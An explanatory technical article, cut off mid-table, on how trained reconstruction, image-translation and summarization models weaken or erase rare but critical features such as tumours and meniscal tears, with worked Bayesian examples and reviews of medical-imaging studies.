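# How learned models erase rare but critical signals from images and text

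## How a model trained on typical examples removes rare ones

Anomaly erasure is the loss or weakening of a rare feature in a model's output when the input contained evidence of it. It can occur in any program trained on examples to clean, sharpen, reconstruct or summarize data. Suppose a patient with a small brain tumour has an MRI scan that collects only a quarter of the usual measurements to save time. The tumour changes some of these measurements by more than noise would. A program trained on thousands of healthy brains then turns the measurements into a sharp, anatomically plausible picture that shows ordinary brain tissue where the tumour is.

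Tricard, Brandstätter and colleagues (2026) describe a slightly less extreme case in *Do Not Let the Prior Heal the Anomaly*. From an image of a real brain tumour, they computed the data that a fast scan would have collected, 64 lines out of 256, and used a generative model to rebuild the image several times. The tumour was still visible in the average of the rebuilt images. But a detector that compared this average with an estimate of the same brain without disease scored the spot below its alarm threshold, and so missed the tumour. Erasure is often partial like this, leaving the feature in the output but too faint for the next person or program to detect.

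The problem can arise in four tasks where the input only partly determines the output. Denoising removes random fluctuations from an image, super-resolution makes a fine image from a coarse one, reconstruction computes an image from indirect, noisy or incomplete measurements, and summarization shortens a text. A coarse pixel may be the average of sixteen fine ones, and infinitely many sets of sixteen values have the same average. An MRI machine records spatial frequencies rather than pixels, and a fast scan records too few of them to determine every pixel. A forty-page hospital record has many accurate one-page summaries. Cohen, Bahat and colleagues (2023) state in *From Posterior Sampling to Meaningful Diversity in Image Restoration* that a degraded image has infinitely many valid restorations.

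Something besides the input therefore has to settle which candidate comes out. In a trained model this is the learned prior, meaning what the model has absorbed from its training data about which outputs are likely. Bayes' rule describes how prior and measurements combine. If x is the true image and y the measurements,

p(x | y) = p(y | x) · p(x) / p(y).

The likelihood, p(y | x), measures how well a candidate image x accounts for the data y. The prior is p(x), and the result, p(x | y), is the posterior, the probability of each image given the data. *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (Burns and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) describes possibilities with low posterior probability and high impact as a key challenge, such as a tumour in a medical image or a small child in the view of a self-driving car.

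### Shrinkage toward the normal value

The simplest case has one number in it. Let x be the brightness of one patch of tissue. Among the training patients x follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean m and variance p. The scanner reads y, which is x plus Gaussian noise of variance n. Multiplying likelihood and prior gives a posterior proportional to

exp[ −(x − m)² / 2p − (y − x)² / 2n ].

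This is again a Gaussian, so its mean lies at its peak, where (x − m)/p = (y − x)/n. Now write r = p/n, the normal variability divided by the noise variance, and solve for x:

posterior mean = m + [r / (1 + r)] · (y − m).

The posterior mean is the average of all images consistent with the data, weighted by probability, and it has the smallest expected squared error of any possible output. A network trained to minimize squared error therefore learns to approximate it, even if its designers never used Bayes' rule. The formula shows that the posterior mean keeps only r/(1 + r) of any departure from normal. That is half the departure when r = 1, where noise and normal variation are equal, and nine tenths when r = 9.

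Suppose, for illustration, that healthy patches have an average brightness of 100 with a standard deviation of 5, the noise also has a standard deviation of 5, and a tumour has a brightness of 130. The model's output for the tumour will average 115. The model removes half of any departure from the healthy average, whether it is a harmless 3 units or the tumour's 30, which is six standard deviations and practically never occurs in healthy tissue. The model's uncertainty estimate doesn't reveal the error either. Its 95% interval runs from about 108 to 122, and over repeated scans of this patient, fewer than one such interval in a thousand would contain the true value of 130. Tricard and colleagues prove more generally that these intervals contain the true value as often as they should when averaged over patients who follow the prior, but can miss it much more often for a component far from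 the normal mean.

The dependence on noise also holds for real images, which have thousands of such quantities, each with its own r, and for modern networks, whose priors are not Gaussian. Tricard and colleagues tested eight generative methods on simulated fast MRI. At an ordinary noise level, the methods kept 89–93% of tumour contrast. At eight times that noise, the four they retested kept 72–84%.

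### A tumour seen once in a thousand training cases

In the Gaussian model, a tumour is just an extreme value of healthy tissue. A more realistic prior has two separate possibilities, tumour and no tumour, with little in between. Suppose tumours occur in 1 of 1,000 training cases, and one patient's measurements are 50 times as probable with a tumour as without one, which is fairly strong evidence. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by 50 gives posterior odds of 50 to 999, so the probability of a tumour is 50/1,049, or about 4.8%.

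The image a reader sees depends on which summary of the posterior the program outputs. A posterior sample is one image drawn at random from those consistent with the data, in proportion to its probability. The most probable image is at the posterior's peak. The comparison below assumes, for simplicity, that a tumour always looks the same when present. For contrast, it includes a second training set in which 5% of cases have tumours.

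| | Tumours in 0.1% of training cases | Tumours in 5% of training cases |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability of a tumour | 4.8% | 72% |
| Posterior mean | a trace, at 4.8% of true contrast | a visible tumour, at 72% of true contrast |
| Random posterior samples | full tumour about once in 21 draws | full tumour in about 72 of 100 draws |
| Most probable image | no tumour | full tumour |

The patient and the measurements are the same in both columns. Only the training set differs.

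The most probable image is the most brittle of these outputs. In the example, it switches from no tumour to full tumour when the training prevalence passes about 2%, and neither image shows how close the decision was. *Learning from small data sets*, a 2023 paper on image priors, plots a one-dimensional example of the same jump. The posterior changes smoothly as the observation moves from just below zero to just above it, but the most probable value jumps from one side to the other. The posterior mean also changes smoothly, but it lies far from the most probable value.

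The posterior mean, which is the average of all the possible answers weighted by their probability, can be an image that resembles nobody's anatomy, or "a highly atypical image", as Friedman and Weiss (2021) put it in *Posterior Sampling for Image Restoration using Explicit Patch Priors*. *FIRM* (2026), which presents a generative method for imaging, demonstrates this with a pair of numbers, only one of which the instrument measures. The other is equally likely to lie near +1.5 or near −1.5, so its posterior mean is 0, where almost no true answer lies. The generative sampler produced both values when run for 50 steps, with weights of 0.49 and 0.51, but gave outputs near the mean when run for a single step. A model that its makers describe as a sampler can therefore behave like an averager if someone cuts the number of steps to save time.

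Samples avoid the averaging, but a small set of them often misses a rare feature. If each sample has a 4.8% chance of containing a tumour, ten samples have a 61% chance of containing none, and it takes 62 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Cohen and colleagues had the same problem when they masked the eyes in photographs of faces and had a generative model fill them in. None of the first ten completions had glasses, and only 2 of 100 did. They therefore generated a hundred images and showed people the five that differed most from one another. Participants in their user study found these sets more varied than random ones. Such a selection might also serve a radiologist better, though it would no longer show how probable each image is.

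The figure of once in 21 draws also assumes a perfect sampler. Burns and Fridovich-Keil examined widely used samplers built on diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. These samplers approximate the likelihood at the intermediate steps. Some of the approximations make the sampler settle too early on one of the prior's alternatives, so the alternatives appear in the wrong proportions. This error can arise even with a linear instrument and Gaussian noise if the prior has more than one peak, as the "healthy or tumour" prior does.

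### Right on average, wrong for the patient

The arithmetic is correct. A doctor who knew only the base rate of 1 in 1,000 and the same measurements should also arrive at 4.8%. If the base rate is correct, the posterior mean has the lowest possible expected squared error, so it would be odd to call the method broken.

One reply is that squared error is the wrong score. If the tumour's full contrast is one unit, the posterior mean in the 4.8% case has an expected squared error of 0.045. An output that never shows a tumour scores 0.048. A perfect posterior sampler, the only one of the three that ever shows the tumour at full strength, scores 0.091. *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (2024) gives a proof that, in general, a posterior sample has exactly twice the mean squared error of the posterior mean. Ranking methods by squared error therefore favours the posterior mean's faint trace of a tumour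 over the posterior sample, and barely distinguishes that trace from an output with no tumour.

Doctors weigh missed tumours and false alarms differently. At a tumour probability of 4.8%, raising the alarm is the better decision if a missed tumour does more than about 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is plausible for many cancers. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (Mai, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a review of 263 studies, points out that squaring an error discards its sign. Training on squared error therefore penalises a model no more for darkening a bright lesion until it vanishes than for adding the same amount of harmless brightness elsewhere.

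The model's base rate can also be wrong, because hospitals do not scan people at random. If 5% of the patients referred for this scan have tumours, the correct probability is 72%, and a model trained on a set in which only 0.1% had them will give a figure that is too low. Experiments that translate brain scans from one type to another show this effect. At the extreme, a model that gives tumours a prior probability of zero will give them a posterior probability of zero, whatever the evidence. Real networks are rarely that strict, but they can come close. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) tested a network that had learned to reconstruct pictures of ellipses from simulated X-ray measurements. When given data from a picture that also contained a bird and a logo, the network completely removed both, though they were plainly visible in the original, and distorted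 the ellipse just above them.

Even with the right base rate, a cleaned image can mislead because it shows tissue rather than a probability. Radiologists who take the image for raw evidence and then allow for the rarity of tumours apply a base rate that the model has already applied, which removes most of the factor of 50 that the scanner supplied.

The usual scores of image quality share this problem with squared error. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale: 10 · log₁₀(peak² / mean squared error), in decibels, where peak is the largest possible pixel value and a higher score is better. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and gives 1 for identical images. Both need a reference image, and researchers usually average them over the whole picture, so a small lesion barely affects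 the score. Mai and colleagues calculate that erasing a clearly resolvable stroke lesion of 100 mm³ changes the PSNR of a brain scan by about 0.03 decibels.

Other scores measure how well a reader or detector finds anomalies. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true anomalies found. It means little without the false alarm rate, since a detector that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all alarm thresholds. It is the chance that a detector ranks a random abnormal case above a random normal one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A cleaning method can raise PSNR while lowering sensitivity or AUROC.

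### What the measurements cannot check

The scanner so far has measured the relevant quantity, if noisily, but many instruments don't measure some of the information in an image at all. Suppose a scanner measures only the sum of two neighbouring pixels. In healthy tissue, both pixels are 5. A tumour adds 4 to the left pixel, so the true values are 9 and 5, and the scanner records 14. A program that reconstructs the image as even, like healthy tissue, returns 7 and 7. This output also adds up to 14, so it matches the measurement exactly, but it shows the tumour as a uniform brightening.

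The general statement uses the matrix A that turns an image into noise-free measurements. Any image x splits into two parts,

x = A⁺A x + (I − A⁺A) x,

where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A (the closest thing to an inverse that exists when A has none) and I is the identity, which leaves an image unchanged. The left-hand term is the measured part. The right-hand term lies in the null space, the part of an image about which the measurements hold no information, so that the prior alone fills it. Applying A to it gives zero. In the two-pixel example the true image 9 and 5 has the measured part 7 and 7 and the null-space part +2 and −2. A tumour commonly has a share in both.

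Engineers often defend a reconstruction by running it back through A and comparing the result with the recorded data. A turns everything in the null space into zero, so this comparison can't detect errors there, such as an erased lesion or an invented blood vessel. Mai and colleagues add that the check grows weaker as scans get faster, because skipping measurements enlarges the null space. The check is still useful for the measured part. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, show that errors a prior causes in that part can be found and corrected from the data without the true image, but finding its errors in the null space requires the true image. They also group with the null space any directions that the instrument measures too weakly for a stable estimate, because amplified noise would swamp them.

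A learned prior fills in missing scanner data better when the patient resembles those in its training images. Bhadra and colleagues trained a network on 2,500 images of adult brains, with two thirds of the scanner data left out. On 69 further adult images, it made visibly smaller errors in the null space than two methods that used no training images. On 69 images of children with epilepsy, taken with different scanners, it lost that advantage and produced false structures.

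*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how far a better network can reduce these errors. The theorem applies to the set of all realistic images that fit a given measurement to within the noise. Any method that agrees with the data and gives tightly clustered answers will, for some true image in that set, get details wrong by up to half the distance between the set's two most different images. This limit depends on the instrument and the range of possible images, not on the network's design. The theorem is about false details that a method adds, but a detail can be negative, as when a lesion is removed. More reassuringly, the paper also proves that a method that agrees with the data can only make this kind of mistake with a detail that is nearly invisible in the measurements, changing them by no more than twice the noise limit.

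Repeated sampling does not reveal what is in the null space either, because the spread of the samples there comes from the prior. Mai and colleagues point out that a prior confident enough to remove a lesion is also confident about the region where the lesion was, so the uncertainty map can show low uncertainty where the error is. That confidence may be inherited from an older method, because true images are scarce in medicine and seismology and developers train on archives of images that an older method reconstructed. *Priors learned from legacy reconstructions inherit undetectable overconfidence* (Siahkoohi and Alemohammad, 2026) proves, with most of the argument checked by computer, that a prior trained on such an archive keeps the older method's assumptions about the null space unchanged, however many real measurements went into the archive. If the archive holds only the single best image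 per patient, as most do, the ideal learned prior leaves no uncertainty there. By the paper's formula for the Gaussian case, a prior with half the true spread gives 95% intervals that contain the truth only about 67% of the time. More data from the same instrument cannot reveal this overconfidence, since two truths that differ only in the null space produce the same measurements. It can be detected with a handful of fully measured patients or a second instrument that measures what the first one misses.

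### Three causes of a missing signal

The remedy for a feature missing from an output depends on why it is missing. The instrument may never have measured it. Mai and colleagues give the example of a bleed in the brain of 5 mm³, about 2 mm across. A standard diffusion scan, the kind of MRI that doctors use to find fresh strokes, has volume elements of roughly 12 to 20 mm³, so it does not resolve the bleed and a reconstruction program has nothing to erase. On a high-resolution scan of another type, the same bleed spans several elements, and a program could erase it. If the signal was never measured, a longer or different scan is needed, because a better network can at best produce a good guess.

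Alternatively, the instrument measured the feature, but the prior outweighed the measurement. This is anomaly erasure in the strict sense. The shrinkage formula describes it, and the tumour at 4.8% is an example. The evidence is still in the raw data, so a different method can recover it. The method could use a training set with more tumours, output something other than the mean, or hold well-measured components at their measured values, which Tricard and colleagues call selective anchoring. To tell this cause from the previous one, an engineer can insert an artificial lesion of known size, compute how much it changes the measurements, and compare that change with the noise. If the change is well above the noise and the lesion is still missing from the output, the program removed it.

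In real patients, it can be hard to tell whether the reconstruction or the scan itself made a signal fainter. Mai and colleagues compared a two-minute brain scan, reconstructed with the help of machine learning, to a ten-minute reference scan in 66 patients. Two radiologists agreed on the main diagnosis in 65. In the remaining patient, a tiny spot, possibly a recent stroke, was fainter on the fast scan. The fast scan differed in image quality, but it also used thicker slices (5 mm instead of 4 mm) in slightly different positions, and the spot was smaller than the thickness of a slice. It is therefore unclear from this one case how much the reconstruction contributed.

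Selection is a cause of loss specific to text. For example, a hospital record states that the patient is allergic to penicillin, and the summary leaves it out. The program had the full sentence, so the loss didn't come from noise or a null space. Perhaps the summaries it learned from seldom mentioned allergies. Leaving important source information out of a summary is called omission. It is easier to catch than a lost tumour in one respect, because anyone can compare the summary with the source. But a summary has to leave most things out, so the comparison only helps once somebody has decided which facts belonged in it.

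## Brain scans translated from one type to another

An MRI examination of the brain usually includes several scans with different settings, because each setting brings out different tissue. T1-weighted scans show anatomy clearly. FLAIR scans darken the fluid around the brain, so swelling and many tumours stand out as bright areas. Every extra scan takes time, so researchers have trained networks to compute one type from another, a task called image translation.

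Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, showed that the mix of healthy and diseased images in the training set can determine whether a tumour appears in the translated scan. One of their networks, trained to turn FLAIR slices into T1 slices, removed tumours that were clearly visible in the input. Another added tumours to healthy brains. The two networks differed mainly in the share of T1 training slices that contained tumours.

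### How an adversarial loss removes a tumour

Many translation programs are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are pairs of networks trained against each other. The generator f turns a FLAIR slice a into a T1 slice f(a). The discriminator D receives real and generated T1 slices and outputs the probability that each is real. D is trained to tell the two groups apart, and f is trained to minimize the average of −log D(f(a)), which is low when D gives generated slices a high probability of being real.

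That formula does not compare f(a) with the same patient's real T1 scan. Suppose that half the FLAIR slices contain tumours, only 10% of the real T1 slices do, and the generator at first translates every slice faithfully. Among 100 real and 100 generated slices, 60 then contain tumours, and 10 of those 60 slices are real. The discriminator's best estimate of the probability that a slice is real is 10/60, or 17%, if it contains a tumour and 90/140, or 64%, if it is healthy. The generator's loss is therefore 1.79 for each slice with a tumour and 0.44 for each healthy one. Erasing tumours lowers the loss until only 10% of the outputs contain one, which means erasing 40 of the 50.

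Under Bayes' rule, strong evidence can outweigh a low base rate. This loss has no term for the evidence in the individual scan, so it penalizes an obvious tumour as much as a doubtful one.

CycleGAN, a widely used design for training without matched pairs of images, adds a safeguard called cycle consistency. A second generator g translates the output back, and training also minimizes |g(f(a)) − a|, the difference between the original image and the one translated back. If f erased a tumour, g should be unable to restore it. But this penalty only requires the translation to be reversible, so it would be zero for a network that swapped tumours and healthy tissue if the return network undid the swap.

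A translated scan can also contain the tumour in a form that people can't see. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how CycleGANs encode content that has no counterpart in the target images as faint, fine-grained patterns, which the return network decodes. For example, a CycleGAN that turns maps into satellite images and back can restore the correct town names, even though the satellite image looks normal. Similarly, a translated brain scan could look healthy to a radiologist but still carry enough information for the return network to redraw the tumour.

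### Eleven training mixes and three losses

Cohen, Luck and Honari started with 1,700 slices, half of which had tumours. They built training sets from 1,400 and held out the other 300, of which 53% had tumours. They varied the share of tumour slices in the T1 training set from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and trained three kinds of model on each mix, for a total of 33 models.

The CycleGAN trained on unpaired slices, and half of the FLAIR slices contained tumours in every mix. The conditional GAN trained on matched pairs, and its discriminator received the FLAIR and T1 slices together. The third model had no discriminator and minimized the L1 loss, the absolute difference between each output pixel and the same pixel in the patient's real T1 slice. In place of a doctor, a small classifier then labelled every translated slice as healthy or tumour. If the translations were faithful,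 the share of tumour labels would be the same for all eleven mixes.

| Loss | Training data | Effect of raising the tumour share from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | unpaired | tumour labels became steadily more common, the largest change of the three |
| Conditional GAN | paired | labels fairly stable, but pixel error changed with the mix |
| L1 | paired | labels most stable, with high error on tumour slices only at 0% |

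The paper charts the shares without printing percentages, so readers can rank the losses but can't get exact figures. The classifier was right only 80% of the time, so even perfect translations would have received many wrong labels. That error rate can't easily explain a trend across the mixes, though it could hide smaller changes. In some examples, the classifier gave the correct label to the translations from all 33 models, even though the tumour shrank in translations from models trained on few tumours and grew in those from models trained on many.

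The ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the loss functions, because the training data also differed. The CycleGAN's source set had 50% tumour images, while the share in its target set varied from 0% to 100%. For the two paired models, the share changed in both sets together, so there was no mismatch. Some of their stability probably comes from this pairing.

The L1 loss also has a weakness that this experiment hardly tested. The median minimizes expected absolute error, and it shows no tumour when the probability of one is 4.8%, as in the earlier rare-event calculation. L1 did well here because a FLAIR slice leaves little doubt about whether there is a tumour. It failed when the training set contained no tumours, because the network had no example of how a bright FLAIR tumour should look on a T1 scan. A new disease would cause the same problem. But the L1 model trained only on tumour slices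 still translated healthy ones, which Cohen, Luck and Honari attribute to the healthy tissue around each tumour.

The scans came from a synthetic data set, BraTS 2013, whose makers had added tumours to healthy brains. A real tumour alters the brain around it, so an added one may be easier for a network to remove. The training mixes were also more extreme than those in most hospital archives, and no radiologist read the results. The experiment therefore shows how translation can erase tumours, but not how often this happens in practice. Cohen, Luck and Honari concluded that doctors should not interpret translated images directly, though they did not object to using them as extra training data for other networks.

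### Predicting what a contrast agent would show

Much of the recent work attempts the harder task of predicting a contrast-enhanced T1 scan from scans taken without a contrast agent. Doctors inject a gadolinium-based agent to make many tumours appear bright, partly because the agent leaks out of damaged blood vessels. A network that could predict this brightening would spare patients the injection's cost and risks. But scans taken without the agent record the leakage only indirectly, so when a bright spot is missing from a synthetic image, the network may have erased the signal or the input may never have contained it.

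Unenhanced scans do seem to contain a good deal of information about enhancement. In *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence* (2025), a network given only unenhanced scans identified 91.5% of patients with an enhancing lesion (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 74.4% of those without one (specificity).

Gkotsis, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Downstream evaluation of synthetic AI-generated T1-weighted contrast-enhanced MR images in glioma segmentation*, trained three networks to synthesize contrast scans, using data from 335 patients with gliomas, a type of brain tumour. The best network's mean error was 6.8% over a whole slice through the tumour but 17.7% in the part of the tumour that takes up contrast. The researchers also trained a separate program for each kind of input to outline the tumours. They scored the outlines by the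 Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 (no overlap with the reference outline) to 1 (a perfect match).

| Input to the outlining program | Dice, whole tumour | Dice, enhancing part |
|---|---|---|
| Three unenhanced scans | 0.875 | 0.434 |
| The same plus synthetic contrast (diffusion model) | 0.874 | 0.487 |
| The same plus synthetic contrast (neural field) | 0.871 | 0.675 |
| The same plus synthetic contrast (both combined) | 0.876 | 0.739 |
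| The same plus real contrast | 0.878 | 0.745 |

The whole-tumour score is almost the same without a contrast image, so it is useless for detecting lost enhancement. A synthetic image contains no information about the patient beyond the three scans that produced it. The rise in the score for the enhancing part from 0.434 to 0.739 therefore suggests that the unenhanced scans already held much of the evidence, and that the outlining program had not learned to use it. *SynerMedGen* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different network and 20 test cases: 0.56 without contrast, 0.62 with synthetic contrast and 0.65 with real contrast.

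The averages don't show failures in individual patients. All three networks from Gkotsis and colleagues almost entirely missed a small lesion at the back of one brain. In a patient who had already had surgery, they all missed a small bright region at the edge of the cavity, which was a possible sign that the tumour had returned and the most important finding for choosing the treatment. The diffusion model also drew a bright ring, typical of aggressive tumours, around a low-grade one. The paper presents these cases as illustrations and doesn't report how often such errors occurred. It also doesn't establish whether the missed lesions had left any trace in the unenhanced scans. Its authors all work for GE HealthCare, which sells contrast agents.

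In *Can AI Detect What Is Not Injected?*, Heidarikahkesh, Schreiter and colleagues (2026) trained a conditional GAN to generate synthetic contrast scans for breast MRI, using 1,870 examinations with matched real contrast scans. They then ran an existing cancer detector, trained only on real contrast scans, on the real and synthetic scans from 69 further examinations with confirmed cancers. It found 63 cancers on the real scans (91%) and 58 on the synthetic ones (84%). Seven cancers were detected only on the real scans and two only on the synthetic ones. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 18% of the time, so the study neither proves a loss nor rules out a substantial one.

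The lesions were clearly dimmer on the synthetic scans, where their typical brightness relative to the rest of the image was about a third lower. A radiologist still rated the quality of 62 of the 69 synthetic images at 4 or 5 out of 5. Some of the difference in brightness may be due to slice thickness, since two of the three input types had slices 4 mm thick, while the real contrast scans had slices less than 2 mm thick.

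*Virtual contrast-enhanced maximum intensity projections from high-b-value diffusion-weighted breast MRI* (2025) tested whether synthetic contrast images help doctors more than the scans they were made from. Two radiologists read projections that condense a whole breast scan into one picture. The cancer detection rate was 90.0% on unenhanced images, 91.4% on synthetic contrast and 94.3% on real contrast. Agreement between the two readers improved more clearly, from 0.39 on the unenhanced images to 0.53 on the synthetic ones, on a score (Cohen's kappa) where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

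The input scan holds less evidence when the target scan measures a different process. *A Dual Path Framework with Hotspot Guided Fusion for Three Dimensional CT* (2026) describes a model that predicts PET scans, which show where tissue takes up a radioactive sugar, from CT scans of head and neck cancer. In one patient, the predicted tumour hotspot was in the right place but dimmer than on the real scan, and in another it had shifted. The paper proposes using the predicted images only to select patients for a real PET scan. This is still risky, because a patient whose predicted hotspot is too dim to meet the selection threshold would not get the real scan.

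### Tissue slides without the dye

Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue with dyes to make cells and disease markers visible under a microscope. Virtual staining predicts the stained image from an unstained slide, or one stain from another. *HistDiT* (2026) notes that an earlier method improved PSNR and SSIM but washed out the regions with the strongest staining, graded 3+, where the marker is most abundant. A pathologist could then grade these regions too low.

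Pathologists can't be relied on to notice errors of this kind. In *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) deliberately stopped training some staining networks too early and mixed their outputs with those of fully trained ones. Three pathologists scored the kidney images without seeing the real stain, and they accepted some that looked realistic but did not match the tissue. PSNR and other pixel scores could not separate good images from bad ones either, even with the real stained slide for comparison.

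Huang and colleagues had more success with repeated round trips. They translated each stained image back to its unstained form and forward again several times, so that inconsistencies accumulated, and trained a classifier on the resulting sequence. On about 2,100 kidney images, it distinguished the outputs of good and bad networks with 99.8% accuracy, without needing the real stain. It also rejected the output of a network that had been trained on too few slides and left out many cell nuclei, a type of failure that wasn't in the classifier's training data. But the test mostly compared good networks with clearly defective ones, so it doesn't show that the classifier would detect one missing group of cells in the output of a good network.

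### Pairs, lesion weights and unmatched classes

Paired training data gives the network a correct answer for each patient. *Semi-Supervised Virtual Staining via Morphology Preservation and Histopathological Realism Constraints* (2026) explains that this remains important because matching the overall distribution of stained images cannot determine which stain belongs at which spot. The 2018 experiment supports that view, though pairs do not help with a disease that appears in none of them.

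Good pairs are also hard to get. *TotalSynth* (2026), a system that computes CT scans from MRI, discarded 350 of 1,800 public pairs because the two scans were poorly aligned or did not match. Its average error on MRI scans from an outside data set was 101 Hounsfield units, the scale of CT brightness, and fell to 62 after further training on local data. These errors are averaged over the image, so they are a poor measure of accuracy on lesions. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation via a Self-Supervised Semantic Bridge* (2026) uses neither pairs nor the adversarial loss. It links MRI and CT through a shared description of anatomy and reports results comparable to those of paired methods.

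Another approach is to give lesions more weight during training. Rege, Dukre and colleagues (2026), in *TuLaBM*, trained a network on paired brain scans with an extra penalty for errors inside the tumour, heaviest near its edge. With the penalty, SSIM rose from 84.2% to 88.7% within the tumour and by nearly as much over the whole image, from 88.1% to 92.4%, so the benefit was not specific to tumours. A second addition, which strengthened the links between tumour regions inside the network, made practically no difference to SSIM in the tumour, although the paper credits it with an independent contribution. The best competing method scored 73.2% in the tumour, so most of the advantage over it came from the basic network. The paper doesn't report how many lesions were lost or kept.

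Rofena, Manchia and colleagues (2025), in *Lesion-Aware Generative Artificial Intelligence for Virtual Contrast-Enhanced Mammography in Breast Cancer*, added lesion weights to a CycleGAN that predicts contrast mammograms. Their cycle loss has the form

|g(f(a)) − a| + γ · |s · (g(f(a)) − a)|,

where s is 1 inside a lesion and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 35 or 100. PSNR barely moved, from 26.79 to 26.88 decibels at best. Error maps of an example tumour showed a clear improvement, but again there is no count of lesions. The formula also has a basic weakness. It checks whether the lesion is present after the round trip, which a hidden pattern can achieve, and not whether it is visible in f(a). A second lesion term, which checks that real contrast images pass through f unchanged, doesn't compare f(a) with the patient's real contrast image either, even though the data set contains it.

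Wu and colleagues addressed the mismatch between the two training sets directly. Their network learns a mask for features that occur in only one set and carries those features separately through the round trip, so the generator is less likely to invent them. They trained it to translate between T1 and FLAIR scans, with only healthy brains in the source set and 60% tumour scans in the target set. On 335 healthy test scans, a tumour detector found false tumours in 22.7% of CycleGAN's outputs and 4.2% of theirs. This is strong evidence that the method reduces invented tumours, but the test set contained no real tumours, so it couldn't show whether the network erases them. When translating from the tumour set to the healthy set, the network is designed to remove the tumour from the output and keep it only in the separate channel. The mask roughly traces the tumour's outline, so a program could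 display it as a warning next to the translated scan.

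## Small lesions lost in fast MRI

Unlike a translation network, which predicts a scan that was never made, a fast-MRI network fills in data that the machine skipped during a real scan. Manufacturers already build fast-MRI networks into their products. Between 2019 and 2024, researchers showed in competitions and simulations that these networks can erase lesions. Since then, research has focused more on whether the usual tests would reveal such a loss and whether it also happens at the lower speeds that hospitals use.

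### Skipping lines of data

An MRI scanner measures how strongly each of many wave patterns, from broad bands to fine ripples, contributes to the image. Engineers call these patterns spatial frequencies and the full grid of measurements k-space. The centre of k-space holds the low frequencies, which carry overall brightness and large shapes, while the outer part holds the high frequencies, which carry sharp edges and small details. The scanner fills k-space one line at a time and can't record each line much faster, so the main way to shorten a scan is to skip lines. Recording a quarter of them is called fourfold acceleration.

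If the scanner records only every second line, a simple reconstruction shows the true image added to a copy of itself shifted by half the image's height. Each pixel is then the sum of two pixels from different places, as in the earlier example where the scanner recorded 14 for two pixels with values 9 and 5. If the scanner records only every fourth line, each pixel is the sum of four.

Modern scanners can separate many of these overlaps because they have several receiver coils, each closer to some parts of the body than to others. Suppose one coil receives the first pixel at full strength and the second at half strength, so it records 9 + 2.5 = 11.5. A coil on the other side does the reverse and records 4.5 + 5 = 9.5. These two equations determine both pixel values, so a learned prior has nothing to fill in. But if each coil receives its more distant pixel at 90% strength instead of half,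 the readings are 13.5 and 13.1. The pixels differ by 4 but the readings differ by only 0.4, which noise can easily hide.

Networks estimate what the coils leave uncertain. Developers take complete scans, delete lines from the data and train a network to restore the full image. The most successful designs alternate between a network that cleans the image and a correction step that pulls its frequencies back toward the values the scanner recorded. The correction protects whatever the scanner measured well, but it can't protect details that depended on lines the scanner skipped.

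### The fastMRI competitions

*Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (Knoll, Murrell and colleagues, 2020) describes the first large public test, run by Facebook AI Research and New York University. Teams reconstructed knee scans from which the organizers had deleted data. Seven radiologists then ranked the four best entries in each category by image quality.

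One knee had a small bone spur that was visible in the complete scan but in none of the four best reconstructions at fourfold acceleration. At eightfold acceleration, all four finalists' reconstructions lost a tear in another patient's meniscus, the pad of cartilage that cushions the knee. The fourfold finalists all had an average SSIM of 0.927 or 0.928, which did not reveal that the spur was missing.

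Knoll and colleagues caution that any reconstruction method might have lost the spur at that speed. They didn't test whether the remaining data still held evidence of the spur, so it is unclear whether the networks erased it or it was already missing from the data. The amount of usable data did affect image quality. With 15 coils, the average SSIM of all entries was 0.924 at fourfold acceleration and 0.895 at eightfold. When the organizers merged the coil signals into a single channel, the fourfold average fell to 0.707. Reassuringly, a metal implant, which distorts the image around it, didn't disrupt any of the finalists' networks.

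The second competition used brain scans, and its organizers asked six radiologists to judge how well each image showed the disease. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020) report in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* that some networks turned an abnormality into a more normal structure, such as a blood vessel or one of the grooves on the brain's surface. These images had high SSIM scores. A radiologist may ask for another scan if the image is blurred, but has no reason to if the abnormality looks like a normal vessel.

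SSIM was still informative about overall quality. In 16 of 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also received the best average rank from the radiologists. But SSIM also responded to differences that don't matter to doctors. One team set the air around the head to almost zero, where the reference images contained faint noise, and this lowered its SSIM by about 0.3 points. By comparison, the three finalists at fourfold acceleration were only 0.005 points apart.

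The radiologists often disagreed. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.457 for fourfold scans and 0.386 for eightfold ones. It rose to 0.781 in a category with scanners from other manufacturers, where the entries differed more. Some of the disagreement therefore came from asking people to rank nearly identical images. Several radiologists commented that they would not accept any of the eightfold images for clinical use.

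### Torn cartilage and prostate cancer

In *End-to-End AI-Based MRI Reconstruction and Lesion Detection Pipeline*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used an automatic detector trained on complete knee scans to measure how often lesions become undetectable in fast MRI. The test images came from 37 people and contained 205 labelled meniscal tears. The detector found 145 of them on the complete scans, a sensitivity of 71%, and far fewer on the fast scans.

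| Reconstruction method | Tears found at fourfold | Tears found at eightfold |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros in place of the missing lines | 13 | 2 |
| CG-SENSE, which uses the coils but no training | 74 | 31 |
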